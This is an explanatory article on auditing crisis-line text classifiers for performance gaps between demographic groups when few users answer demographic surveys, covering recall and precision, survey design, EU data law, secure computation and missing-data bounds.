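# Auditing a text classifier for performance gaps between demographic groups when few users disclose their demographics

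## What the audit measures and why so few users are counted

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to a category. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam. Crisis services, where people in distress talk to a counsellor by text message or online chat, use them to pick out the messages that someone should answer first. A classifier can work well overall and still work badly for some of the people who write in. An audit for performance gaps checks for this by comparing the classifier's errors across subgroups. A subgroup is the set of users who share an answer to a demographic question (on gender, sexual orientation or ethnicity, say) or a combination of answers. The comparison is simple arithmetic once the auditor knows who belongs to which subgroup, but the auditor usually knows this only for the minority of users who answered an optional survey.

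### How a message becomes a flag

Cerebral, an American company that provides mental health care online, ran a fairly simple classifier of this kind. Its patients could write to their care team about anything from an appointment to thoughts of suicide, and a reply took more than nine hours on average. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes the system the company built to find urgent messages sooner. A filter first passes on only messages that contain at least one of 275 words and phrases common in crisis texts. A statistical model then adds up weights for the words and short phrases in each remaining message and converts the total into a probability that the message signals a crisis (suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence or self-injury). The system flags messages whose probability exceeds a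 fixed threshold for crisis specialists, who read them and mark each flag as right or wrong. With the system running, the typical wait before a specialist triaged a flagged message fell to between 8 and 13 minutes.

People choose the threshold based on how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm. Cerebral's team asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would read to avoid missing one real crisis, and after some discussion they settled on 20. A miss therefore counts as 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a message has probability p of being a crisis, the expected harm is 20 × p if it is left unflagged and 1 × (1 − p) if it is flagged. These are equal at p = 1/21, which gives a threshold of about 0.048. The company ran the system at a lower threshold, 0.01, which catches more real crises but raises more false alarms.

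Applying the same threshold to everyone can produce a gap between groups. If people in some subgroup describe a crisis in words that were rare in the training texts, the model may give their messages lower probabilities, and more of them will fall below the threshold. Swaminathan and colleagues worried about this for patients aged 18 to 21, whose slang might differ from that of older patients, so they tested the system on that group separately. It caught 97.6% of the young patients' crisis messages, compared with 97.5% overall. They could run this check because a healthcare provider has its patients' ages on file.

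### The four counts and the scores

To score a classifier, the auditor needs a reference label for each text, meaning a human judgment of whether the text really belongs to the category. A text that does belong, according to its label, is a positive. Setting the labels against the flags gives four counts, which together make up the confusion matrix:

- true positives, the positives that the classifier flagged;
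- false negatives, the positives that it missed;
- false positives, the false alarms;
- true negatives, the texts that it rightly left alone.

*Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (Shukla, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) includes a matrix of this sort for Supportiv, an anonymous American service that puts people with similar troubles into small group chats under a trained moderator. When the classifier flags a message as possibly suicidal, the moderator asks the user about it directly and refers anyone in immediate danger to crisis care. Moderators can also start this procedure on their own judgment, and their decision to start it serves as the reference label. The usual scores can be calculated from the 2024 counts, which were 12,602 true positives, 1,799 false negatives, 14,735 false positives and 140,666 true negatives.

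| Score | Meaning | Calculation | Supportiv, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of positives that the classifier flags | 12,602 / (12,602 + 1,799) | 87.5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged texts that are positives | 12,602 / (12,602 + 14,735) | 46.1% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 12,602 / (2 × 12,602 + 1,799 + 14,735) | 60.4% |
| Base rate | Share of all texts that are positives | 14,401 / 169,802 | 8.5% |
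| Accuracy | Share of all texts that the classifier gets right | 153,268 / 169,802 | 90.3% |

Recall matters most to users in danger, because each false negative is a person the classifier missed. Precision matters most to the moderators, who handle the false alarms. F1 combines the two scores and stays close to the lower one. For example, a classifier with 100% recall and 10% precision has an F1 of 18%, whereas an ordinary average would be 55%.

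Accuracy, the most familiar of the five scores, is the least useful here. Shukla and colleagues, all current or former Supportiv employees, present 90.3% as a high degree of accuracy. But a program that never flagged anything would have been 91.5% accurate on the same chats, because 91.5% of them were not positives. At Cerebral, where the base rate was 0.55%, the same program would have been more than 99% accurate.

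Higher precision tends to come with lower recall, as data from SafeUT, a text-based crisis line, show. In *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023) trained two models to separate higher-risk from lower-risk conversations, using 5,992 crisis conversations with clients in Utah, Idaho and Nevada. About 15% were higher risk. A neural network reached 62% recall and 60% precision. A simpler model based on word frequencies reached 76% precision but only 40% recall, so it missed three in five higher-risk conversations. An auditor who compared groups on precision alone could easily favour the wrong model.

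All of these scores depend on the accuracy of the reference labels. SafeUT's labels were the counsellors' own risk ratings, which they often made while busy with several clients. When four reviewers reread the 32 conversations that the network had supposedly missed, they judged 15 of them to be lower risk. They reread only conversations where the network and the counsellor disagreed, so this does not give an error rate for the labels as a whole. Supportiv's moderators could see the classifier's flags while deciding on their labels, so they probably agreed with it more often than they would have if they had judged blind.

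### What an average can hide

Scores for separate types of crisis show that a good overall figure can hide a poor specific one. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports results for eight types, from abuse to violence towards others, with accuracy between 97.7% and 99.0% for each. Eating disorders have one of the higher accuracies, 98.6%, but the lowest recall, 91.7%. The ten missed cases barely lower the accuracy because it also counts all the conversations that had nothing to do with eating disorders. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier for krisenchat, a German crisis chat for young people, and found an overall accuracy of 79%. Recall was 100% for conversations without suicidal content but 65% for those with suicidal thoughts. Averaging the category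 scores with equal weight does not solve this, because a high score on the easy category raises the average. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers report recall on the positives alongside the average.

With groups of people the arithmetic is harsher, because the groups can be so small. Overall recall is a weighted average of the recalls of the subgroups, and the weight of each subgroup is its share of the positives:

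overall recall = (w₁ × recall₁) + (w₂ × recall₂) + …

A subgroup that sends 1% of the urgent messages can lower overall recall by at most one percentage point, even if the classifier misses all of that subgroup's messages. Someone watching only overall recall would attribute such a small drop to chance. The auditor has to split the data by subgroup, which requires knowing the users' demographics.

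### How many users disclose

Broadbent and colleagues could not split the SafeUT results by demographic group because the service does not systematically collect potentially identifying information, and they had no demographic data on any client. They list this as a limitation and add that their results may not apply to people of other racial, ethnic or cultural backgrounds.

Supportiv asks users for their demographics, but the questions are voluntary and come at the end of the session. Shukla and colleagues report that in 2024, 69.39% of users gave no gender, and most gave no race or ethnicity either. The disclosure rate for gender, the share of users who answered that question, was thus about 31%. Supportiv counted 14,401 users with suicidal thoughts that year, in nearly 450,000 visits. If they gave their gender as often as everyone else did, an audit by gender could use about 4,400 of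 them. Going by the published percentages, about 370 of those were non-binary. A subgroup that made up one respondent in 200 would have about 20 users with suicidal thoughts.

Other services get fewer answers. Crisis Text Line, an American service, handled 1.5 million conversations in 2025 and takes its demographics from an optional survey afterwards, with a response rate of about 13% (*2025 Trends National and State Insights*, 2026). It had 1,239 texters in Alaska. At that rate, about 160 of them would have answered, so the 0.8% of respondents aged 65 or over must be one or two people. Shout, a British text line, also sends its survey after the conversation. In *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale*, Liu, Peach and colleagues (2021) studied 271,445 Shout conversations from 2018 to 2020 and found that 13.75% had a completed survey. Imperial College London's *Part 6*, which uses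 a longer run of Shout data up to the end of 2025, reports a known age for about 32% of conversations and a known region for below 19%. Disclosure rates therefore differ by question, and a single figure for "the survey" can mislead.

Many people outside crisis services also withhold their demographics. *Sexual orientation and gender identity data* describes a survey that a patient assistance programme asked 21,754 people to complete. Only 39.07% answered any of it, and about two in five of those skipped race and ethnicity but answered the rest. Ten people identified as genderqueer.

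Two services look like exceptions, but their data have limits. Grimland, Liberman and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection*, had the user's gender for all but 147 of 17,564 chats from Sahar, an Israeli chat helpline. The record allowed only two genders, however, so an auditor could not use it to find non-binary users. At krisenchat, counsellors note a user's gender if it comes up in the chat. Gender was missing for only 1.3% of the sample that Hug, Kohls and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Young males in crisis*, but they had first dropped 9,631 users for missing data and kept 9,584. A low rate of missing answers in a published table may therefore only mean that the researchers had already removed users with missing data.

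Research on suicide-risk detection in social media posts also often lacks demographic data. García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, reviewed 18 studies and found that 8 directly reported basic demographic characteristics of the people in the sample. Several of the others used anonymous datasets that didn't include age or gender. To be counted among the eight, a study only had to describe its sample, which is much less than scoring the classifier separately for each group. In the studies that reported gender, women and girls made up between 63.4% and 100% of the sample.

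### An invented service

The numbers in this example are made up, and every later step of the audit uses them.

A crisis service has 100,000 test conversations, each with a reference label and a classifier output. Of these, 15,000 come from respondents, the users who answered the demographic survey. This 15% share is in line with the response rates at Crisis Text Line and in the earlier Shout data. Heterosexual respondents account for 9,000 of the 15,000 conversations and asexual respondents for 60.

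| | Heterosexual users | Asexual users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 9,000 | 60 |
| True positives | 720 | 4 |
| False negatives | 180 | 2 |
| False positives | 480 | 3 |
| True negatives | 7,620 | 51 |
| Base rate | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Recall | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Precision | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| F1 | 68.6% | 61.5% |
| Accuracy | 92.7% | 91.7% |

Taken at face value, the results show that the classifier misses one in five urgent conversations from heterosexual users and one in three from asexual users. Accuracy differs by only one percentage point between the two groups, so comparing it would not have revealed this gap. Pooled recall would not have revealed it either. It is 79.9% for the two groups together, and would still have been 79.5% if the classifier had missed all six urgent conversations from asexual users.

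The auditor cannot use the 85,000 conversations from non-respondents, although the service has labelled and scored all of them, because the auditor cannot tell which came from asexual users. If asexual users are as common among non-respondents as among respondents, the test set contains another 340 of their conversations. That is a large assumption, because people who answer such surveys may differ from people who do not.

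A test set of 100,000 conversations yields only 60 for asexual users, and the subgroup's recall depends on the six that are positives. If the classifier had flagged just one more of those six, recall for asexual users would have been 83.3%, and the 13-point gap, which an auditor would want to report at once, would have changed direction.

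## Asking users about gender, orientation, identity and ethnicity

The hypothetical service can count 60 conversations with asexual users only because its survey offered "asexual" as an answer. A shorter list of options would have grouped those users under "other". If the survey had appeared at a different point in the conversation, the count might have been 20 or 200.

### When to ask

Supportiv, Crisis Text Line and Shout all ask for demographics once the conversation has ended. A form at the start would reach nearly everyone, but it would delay a person in danger, and some users would suspect that their answers affected how quickly they got a reply. Recording demographics during the conversation, as krisenchat's counsellors do with gender, would work badly for sexual orientation, because users who mention theirs unprompted are probably often seeking help with it. An audit based on such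 notes would compare conversations about being gay with conversations about other problems.

Asking afterwards also makes it easier to refuse. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) designed a way to check recruitment software for bias. They would ask applicants for their demographics once the applicants know whether they got the job, so that nobody answers for fear of losing it. They leave open how the outcome affects people's willingness to answer.

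In a crisis service, that effect could distort recall. A user whose urgent message the classifier failed to flag may give up waiting and never see the survey. Those false negatives then drop out of the audit, so recall among respondents overstates recall among all users. A text line can recover some of them by also sending the survey to people who left early.

### Which answers to offer

The main American guidance is the National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), which an expert panel wrote for the National Institutes of Health. For gender, the panel recommends two questions, one on the sex recorded at birth and one on current gender. The second offers "female", "male", "transgender" and a space for another term. Asking only about current gender would miss some transgender users, because a trans woman may tick "female", and only her answer about the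 sex recorded at birth would distinguish her from other women. But the question about birth is intrusive, and a service that doesn't plan to analyse transgender users separately has little reason to ask it.

Sexual orientation can mean what people call themselves, whom they are attracted to or whom they have sex with, and the three do not always match. The panel advised against mixing them, according to Healthcare IT News' *NIH-funded study offers recommendations for measuring gender and sexual orientation*. For a text classifier, what people call themselves is probably the most useful measure, because vocabulary is likely to follow the community a person identifies with.

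The panel's options for orientation are "lesbian or gay", "straight", "bisexual" and a write-in answer, with "Two-Spirit" added for Native American respondents. Asexual users would have to write in their orientation, and non-binary users their gender. Someone then has to sort the written answers, and some people will skip the question rather than type. Adding "asexual" to the list avoids this for asexual users, but makes the results harder to compare with surveys that use the standard wording. The panel asked for research on adding options such as "queer" and "questioning", and on how to ask adolescents, who make up much of the traffic at services like krisenchat.

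Intersex users, whose bodies do not fit the usual definitions of male or female, need a separate question. The NIH recommends asking about a doctor's diagnosis. Researchers do not yet know how many people without such a diagnosis use "intersex" as a gender identity, so it would be unclear what users meant if they selected it from a list of genders.

The main choice in asking about ethnicity is whether to let people tick several boxes. US census forms have allowed more than one race since 2000, while the 2021 form for England and Wales had people tick one box, with several "mixed" options among them. Allowing only one tick makes the arithmetic easier because the subgroups don't overlap. Allowing several keeps more detail, and the auditor can still combine them into a "mixed" category later. If the form doesn't record which groups a "mixed" user meant, the auditor can't recover them from the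 answer.

A missing answer can also mean different things, and the service should store each with its own code.

| Record | What happened | Treatment in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsure" | The user answered, and is unsure | A subgroup of its own |
| "Prefer not to say" | The user saw the question and declined | Non-respondent, counted as a refusal |
| Blank | The user saw the question and skipped it, perhaps by accident | Non-respondent, counted as a skip |
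| Not shown | The user left before the survey appeared | Non-respondent, counted as unreached |

If all four outcomes are recorded as an empty field, the auditor loses a subgroup and can't tell a refusal from a lost connection. Many refusals suggest that users distrust the question, while many users not reaching it suggests that it comes too late. On an orientation question, "unsure" can mean that a user, such as a teenager, is still working out the answer, or that the user doesn't understand the terms. Separate options for "I'm not sure yet" and "I don't understand the question" distinguish these cases.

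### Merging categories

An auditor with six positives in a subgroup will want to merge that subgroup with another. Suppose the invented service also has 540 conversations with pansexual respondents and 300 with respondents who call themselves queer. Recall for heterosexual users is 80.0%.

| Subgroup | Positives | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asexual | 6 | 4 | 66.7% |
| Pansexual | 54 | 46 | 85.2% |
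| Queer | 30 | 21 | 70.0% |
| Asexual and pansexual | 60 | 50 | 83.3% |
| Asexual and queer | 36 | 25 | 69.4% |
| All three | 90 | 71 | 78.9% |

Merging asexual with pansexual users gives ten times as many positives as asexual users alone and a much steadier recall estimate, but that estimate almost entirely reflects pansexual users. Even if the classifier had missed all six urgent conversations from asexual users, recall for the merged group would have been 76.7%, close to the figure for heterosexual users.

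The table also shows why the auditor must decide how to merge groups before seeing any results. Depending on the merger, the smaller groups do 3.3 points better than heterosexual users, 1.1 points worse or 10.6 points worse. An auditor who knows these figures can determine the conclusion by choosing the categories, and may do so unintentionally because each merger can be plausibly justified.

A workable rule sets a minimum number of positives per category and specifies which category each smaller one joins. The auditor may look at the number of positives in each category while writing the rule, because those counts come from the reference labels and contain no information about the classifier's errors. The rule should merge groups because they are likely to write about a crisis in similar ways. This is easier to argue for bisexual and pansexual users than for asexual and pansexual users,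 who may have little in common except that both groups are small. The service should keep the original answers so that it can undo a merger when it has more data.

### People who belong to several subgroups

A bisexual, non-binary user who ticks two ethnic groups belongs to four subgroups. If the classifier misses this user's urgent message, recall falls in all four. An auditor who finds four gaps may mistake them for four separate pieces of evidence when missed messages from the same few users account for all of them. The auditor can check this quickly by counting how many missed conversations the subgroups share.

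Overlap between groups also complicates comparisons, because a user who ticked both "Black" and "white" would count in both groups when comparing Black and white users. One solution is to compare the users who ticked a given box with all the respondents who did not.

The classifier may also do badly only for a particular combination, such as young gay men from one ethnic group, which the separate comparisons could miss. Checking every combination is rarely possible. Five genders, seven orientations and six ethnic groups give 210 combinations. If the invented service's 15,000 respondent conversations were spread evenly, each combination would have about 71, including seven positives. Real users are not spread evenly, so most combinations would have at most one positive. The design by He and colleagues supports such combinations, but they describe getting reliable results for the smallest ones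 as an unsolved problem. It is more practical to name a few combinations in advance and explain why they were chosen.

### What European law allows

Most of these answers belong to the "special categories" of data in Article 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). These categories include data that reveal racial or ethnic origin and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, but not gender or age. Nobody may process special-category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. Messages to a crisis service are almost certainly health data, so a European service already needs an exception to handle them, but an exception for providing care does not obviously cover testing software.

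Two exceptions suit an audit. One is the user's explicit and freely given consent for a specified purpose. He et al. argue that a hiring company can seldom rely on consent, because applicants may be afraid to refuse. A person in a suicidal crisis is hardly freer to refuse a service they depend on, which is another reason to ask afterwards. The other exception is substantial public interest, which requires a separate law that sets out the purpose and the safeguards.

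The EU's AI Act is such a law. Its Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk AI systems (roughly, the developers) process special-category data to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) deleted that paragraph and inserted a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. Article 4a keeps the permission and extends it to deployers, the organisations that use a system, and to AI systems that are not high-risk. A crisis service can therefore use it whether it built its classifier or bought it. For these newcomers it is only a permission, with no duty to look for bias. The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

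- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits prevent re-use, and the organisation applies up-to-date security measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls;
- no other party receives the data or has access to them;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
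- its records explain why the processing was necessary.

The National Law Review reported that the EU's data-protection authorities pressed for tight limits while the amendment was still a proposal. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary" throughout. On a strict reading, the condition on other parties prevents the service from sending survey answers to an outside auditor under Article 4a. The service would have to run the calculation itself or obtain its users' consent.

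It is less clear whether the permission covers continuous checks on a system already in use. He and colleagues, writing before the amendment passed, expected it to cover only the data used for training, validating and testing a system. The final text refers back to the rules on those data for providers of high-risk systems, but its paragraph for everyone else does not. The permission more clearly covers an audit on a fixed test set, like the invented service's, than live monitoring.

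A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR itself. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, October 2026) reported that the member states had agreed on their position and wanted to keep the current definition of personal data. The European Parliament had not yet agreed on its position.

### Small cells and re-identification

A table of results can reveal information about individuals even without their names. If an audit reported one positive case among Crisis Text Line's one or two Alaskan respondents aged 65 or over, anyone who knew of an older Alaskan who used the service could infer that this person had been in crisis.

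A reader can sometimes learn something about one person by comparing two tables, even if neither table reveals it alone. Suppose the invented service reports 60 conversations from asexual users in March, six of them positives, and updates the figures in April to 61 conversations and seven positives. A reader who knows that an asexual friend wrote to the service in April can work out that the friend's message was urgent.

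The usual defence is a minimum cell size, where the service publishes nothing for a subgroup with fewer than, say, ten people. It also hides a second subgroup if readers could work out the first by subtracting from the total. Another defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise to each published count so that no one can tell whether a particular person is in the data. As He and colleagues note, the noise can make results from small datasets unreliable. If it shifts a count by up to two, the 720 true positives among heterosexual users hardly change, but the four among asexual users could become anything from two to six, and their recall anything from 33% to 100%. Both defences therefore remove the most information about the smallest subgroups, which are often the ones the audit is for.

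### Computing recall without seeing anyone's answer

Secure multi-party computation lets organisations calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to each other. He and colleagues used it in a monitoring system designed with staff of InfoJobs, a Spanish job site. The computation is shared between the hiring company and an independent organisation, such as a research centre or a charity. The procedure would work as follows for the invented service.

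1. The service sends the user to a web page run by the third party, with a code in place of a name.
2. The user answers or declines. The third party turns the answer into a number, say 5 for "asexual", and uses −1 for anyone who declines.
3. The third party draws a random number, say 8,317, and splits the answer into two shares. It sends 5 + 8,317 = 8,322 to the service, keeps −8,317 and deletes the original answer. The shares add up to 5, but neither reveals it alone. (In practice the arithmetic wraps around at a large number, as a clock does at 12, so the size of a share gives nothing away.) The service receives a share for every user, so it cannot tell who answered.
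4. The two parties' computers run a joint calculation on the shares. For each conversation, they test whether the hidden number is 5. The result, 1 for yes and 0 for no, stays hidden as well.
5. The calculation combines these hidden results with the flags and reference labels that the service already holds, adds everything up and releases only the group result.

For a subgroup g, with each term equal to 1 or 0, the result is:

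recall in g = Σ (flagged × positive × in g) / Σ (positive × in g)

He and colleagues call the same formula "equal opportunity", replacing "flagged" with a good outcome, such as being hired, and "positive" with "qualified". For the invented service's asexual users, the method gives 4/6, the same as an ordinary calculation. It adds no noise, which is its main advantage over differential privacy for small groups. In tests on artificial data for 10 to 10,000 applicants, its results differed from those of ordinary calculations by about one part in a billion.

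The computing requirements are modest. The job site's trial covered 1,778,532 applications from the first half of 2024 and took about 46 minutes on a cluster of up to 12 machines. It required more staff time, about five months of a data scientist's work plus help from colleagues. Most of that time went into joining databases, preparing the figures and designing the display.

In the trial, the company acted as both parties and used only age and gender, which candidates had already given to the site. The trial shows that the calculation is feasible. It doesn't show whether people would share their ethnicity or orientation this way, or how fast the system would run between two separate organisations. In a crisis service, sending users to another organisation's web page after a hard conversation could lower the disclosure rate, or raise it if they trust a university with their answers more than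 they trust the service.

The privacy guarantee also depends on both parties following the rules and never pooling their shares, which they could combine to recover every answer. The third party briefly sees each answer before splitting it, though splitting it in the user's browser would avoid this.

The method hides the input data, but its results can still reveal an applicant's group. The trial's display allowed daily monitoring of individual job offers. On an offer with few applicants, subtracting one day's group totals from the next day's could reveal the newest applicant's group. A service that adopts the method should build a minimum cell size into the joint calculation so that it never releases small totals. He and colleagues leave the minimum to be set case by case.

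### Whether to collect the data at all

A service can avoid all of these problems by not asking. Data that a service never collected cannot leak, and no court or hostile government can demand them. An anonymous service also depends on its users believing that nobody is keeping records on them. He and colleagues report a similar worry in industry, that collecting sensitive data can damage candidates' trust if it seems intrusive. They add that distrustful people withhold answers, which leaves a sparse and biased sample. A service that asks could therefore lose some of its users' trust and get only six positives.

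The Movement Advancement Project (2022), an American think tank that works on LGBT policy, gives the standard reply: "Being counted on a survey means we can be counted in policy." If a classifier failed a small subgroup that had not been counted, nobody would notice, because overall recall would barely change. EU lawmakers accepted a version of this argument when they described finding and correcting bias as a substantial public interest.

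The reply is convincing only for questions whose answers the service will use. Before adding a question, the service should know which comparison it would make, expect enough positives to learn something from that comparison (over several years if necessary) and be willing to change the classifier if it finds a gap. A question on gender will usually meet these conditions. A question that lists a dozen orientations may not meet them at a small service, but could at one that handles 1.5 million conversations a year.

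## Whether users who answer resemble those who do not

The invented service has the user's sexual orientation for 15,000 of its 100,000 test conversations. Its figure of 80.0% recall for heterosexual users rests on 900 positives from survey respondents. If 15% of heterosexual users with an urgent message answered the survey, another 5,100 positives came from heterosexual users who did not. The 80.0% holds for them only if the classifier catches the same share of their positives as it does of the respondents'.

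### Three ways for answers to go missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. He and colleagues apply the three standard categories to voluntary disclosure:

- **Missing completely at random.** Every user has the same chance of answering. This would happen if a software fault stopped the survey link from going out after a random half of conversations and everyone who got the link answered.
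- **Missing at random.** The chance of answering depends only on things the service has recorded for everyone. For example, people who write at 3 a.m. may answer less often because they fall asleep, but among those people, asexual and heterosexual users answer equally often.
- **Missing not at random.** The chance depends on the missing answer itself, even among users whose records look alike. A gay teenager whose parents check the phone may skip the question on orientation when a straight teenager in the same position would not.

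He and colleagues consider it nearly impossible for answers to be missing completely at random when disclosure is voluntary, and quite likely that they are missing not at random. The survey data alone cannot show whether answers are missing at random or not at random, because distinguishing the two requires the answers that users did not give.

### When respondents' recall is the subgroup's recall

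For an audit of recall, the category matters less than a narrower condition. Respondents' recall equals the whole subgroup's recall when disclosure is unrelated to whether the classifier errs, within that subgroup's positives:

P(flagged | positive, in g, answered) = P(flagged | positive, in g)

*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) relies on a condition of this form for data in which people choose whether to reveal their group.

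Disclosure can satisfy the condition without being random. *Fairness Risks for Group-conditionally Missing Demographics* (2024) deals with groups that disclose at different rates, such as older applicants for entry-level jobs who would rather not give their age. If asexual users answer half as often as heterosexual users for a reason like this, the survey loses the same share of their caught messages as of their missed ones. The auditor has fewer positives, but the recall estimate is not biased.

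Answers that are missing at random can still bias estimates of recall. People who write a lot may be more willing to fill in a survey, and they also give the classifier more text. Respondents' messages would then be easier to classify than everyone else's.

Users in acute crisis are the most worrying case. Someone who sends two short messages and then leaves has given the classifier little to go on and never sees the survey. If the classifier was already in use, some of the users it missed will also have given up waiting. Suppose that 16% of the heterosexual users whose urgent messages the classifier flagged went on to answer, but only 12% of those it missed:

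| Heterosexual users' positives | Flagged | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 720 | 180 | 80.0% |
| Non-respondents | 3,780 | 1,320 | 74.1% |
| All | 4,500 | 1,500 | 75.0% |

The auditor sees only the top row. A difference of four percentage points in the chance of answering has raised recall by five points.

Respondents give an unbiased estimate of precision if disclosure is unrelated to errors among the subgroup's flagged texts. This condition can fail even when the one for recall holds. Suppose instead that 10% of heterosexual users with an urgent message answer, whether or not the message is flagged, and 20% of those without one answer. The recall estimate is then unbiased. But the 720 true positives among respondents represent 7,200 among all heterosexual users, and the 480 false positives represent 2,400, so precision is 75% rather than the 60% calculated from respondents.

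### How far off the figure could be

A subgroup's recall is a weighted average of two recalls, one for its respondents and one for its non-respondents. If d is the share of the subgroup's positives that came from users who disclosed, then:

true recall = d × respondent recall + (1 − d) × non-respondent recall

The auditor can measure recall for respondents but not for non-respondents, whose recall could be anything from 0 to 1. If respondents account for a share d = 0.15 of the group's actual positives and their recall is 0.80, the group's true recall is at least 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12 and at most 0.12 + 0.85 = 0.97.

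Economists call this approach partial identification, which *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) describes as deriving bounds on a quantity when the assumptions do not determine its exact value. The width of the range is always 1 − d, so more conversations do not narrow it. A service with ten million conversations and the same disclosure rate would also get a range of 12% to 97%. At Supportiv's 31% disclosure rate for gender, the range would be 25% to 94%, and narrowing it to ten percentage points would require a 90% disclosure rate.

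The bounds are nearly useless for comparing groups. Recall was 66.7% among asexual users who answered, but it could be anywhere from 10% to 95% among all asexual users. Heterosexual users' recall could therefore be anywhere from 87 points higher than asexual users' to 83 points lower. He and colleagues recommend reporting bounds when answers are probably missing not at random, but warn that they may be too wide to act on.

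These ranges assume that d is known, but the service cannot calculate d for a single subgroup. It can count how many of its positives came from respondents overall. To do the same for asexual users, it would need to know how many asexual users sent urgent messages, including those who did not disclose their orientation. If d for asexual users is 5%, their recall lies between 3% and 98%, and if d is 40%, it lies between 27% and 87%.

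### Who answers

An outside estimate of a subgroup's size would give its disclosure rate:

subgroup's disclosure rate = overall disclosure rate × (share of respondents in the subgroup / share of all users in the subgroup)

For Shout, Liu and colleagues estimated the share of all users by training a model to recognise three groups from the text of their conversations. They trained it on conversations with a completed survey and then applied it to the rest of the data. Combining their figures with the overall survey rate of 13.75% gives the last column here:

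| Group | Share in the survey | Predicted share of all texters | Implied disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 13 or under | 6.63% | 4.35% | 21% |
| Autistic | 6.18% | 1.28% | 66% |
| Non-binary | 4.94% | 1.60% | 42% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that all three groups may be more likely than others to complete the survey. The size of the effect is doubtful, because it is hard to believe that two-thirds of autistic texters answer a survey that only one in seven texters answers overall. The words that most influenced the model's predictions included "autism" and "aspergers", so it probably missed many autistic texters who never mentioned their diagnosis. Each one it missed lowers the predicted share of autistic texters and makes them seem more likely to answer than they are. A fairer comparison would use the model's predicted share for both respondents and non-respondents, so that its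 errors would be similar in both groups.

The Shout analysis also left out 85,803 conversations that were unusually short or long. The researchers assumed that texters in the very short ones had not engaged, and the very long ones typically involved very high risk. An auditor would particularly want to compare both kinds of user with respondents.

*Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* reports a similar pattern for gender in a survey of 5,294 people. Between 0.1% and 31.9% of participants skipped any given question. People under 35, people with a history of self-harm and people whose gender was neither man/boy nor woman/girl skipped less. All participants had already agreed to take part, so the result applies to skipping questions, not to ignoring the survey altogether.

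He and colleagues give the opposite example, in which minority members are less likely to disclose. Both patterns are plausible. A job applicant may see only risk in disclosing a minority identity to an employer, while someone who has just spent an hour telling a service about being non-binary reveals little more by answering a demographic question. An auditor shouldn't assume that the bias runs in the same direction as in another setting.

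Crisis Text Line has published the most about its own survey, whose response rate has varied. Gallo, Pisani and colleagues (2019) report in *Linguistic-Based Methods for Understanding Survey Response Vs Non-Response* that texters from 251,260 conversations received an invitation between July and November 2017, and that 15% to 19% responded, depending on the question. Crisis Text Line's *NationalSummary 2022* (2023) gives an average response rate of about 21%, and by 2025 the rate had fallen to about 13%. A change in recall between two yearly audits could therefore come from a change in who answers the survey.

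The 2022 summary also describes 54% of respondents as LGBTQ+. If 21% of texters answered, the same arithmetic used for recall shows that the LGBTQ+ share of all texters could be anything from 11% to 90%.

Risk also differs between the groups. Crisis Text Line's *Varying Vulnerabilities, Common Strengths* covers 386,253 conversations from 2019 to 2022 with respondents aged 17 or under. Counsellors recorded suicidal thoughts in over 37% of conversations with trans texters, compared with 27% for those who identified only as girls or women and 29% for those who identified only as boys or men. The figures were 33% for gay or lesbian texters and 25% for heterosexual texters. If being suicidal changes a person's chance of answering, these groups' disclosure rates will differ for that reason alone. Counsellors fill in their form whether or not the texter answers the survey, so the service could compare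 the risk of respondents and non-respondents, but the brief does not include that comparison.

Where a service already holds its users' demographics, researchers can compare respondents with non-respondents directly. *Satisfaction, Perceived Usefulness, and Therapeutic Alliance as Correlates of Participant Engagement* makes this comparison for a children's online mental health service, where 52 of 213 eligible members answered a questionnaire. It found no significant demographic differences, but with so few respondents this is weak evidence that the groups are alike. The ethnicity rows in its table also account for only 76 of the 161 non-respondents. However, non-respondents had completed significantly fewer coaching or therapy sessions. This difference may matter more for an audit, because people who engage less probably also write less.

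There is little other evidence. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of methods for incomplete data, notes a "striking lack of studies" in the area.

### What the service can check

**Overall performance.** The service has flags and reference labels for everyone, so it can compare the classifier's recall for respondents and non-respondents without knowing anyone's demographics. Suppose the invented service's 100,000 conversations include 10,000 positives:

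| All users' positives | Flagged | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,200 | 300 | 80.0% |
| Non-respondents | 6,300 | 2,200 | 74.1% |

With this many positives, a difference of almost six points is unlikely to be due to chance. If the service used separate codes for users who refused to answer, skipped the question or left before the survey, it should calculate recall for each group. Low recall only among users who left early would point to the acute-crisis problem.

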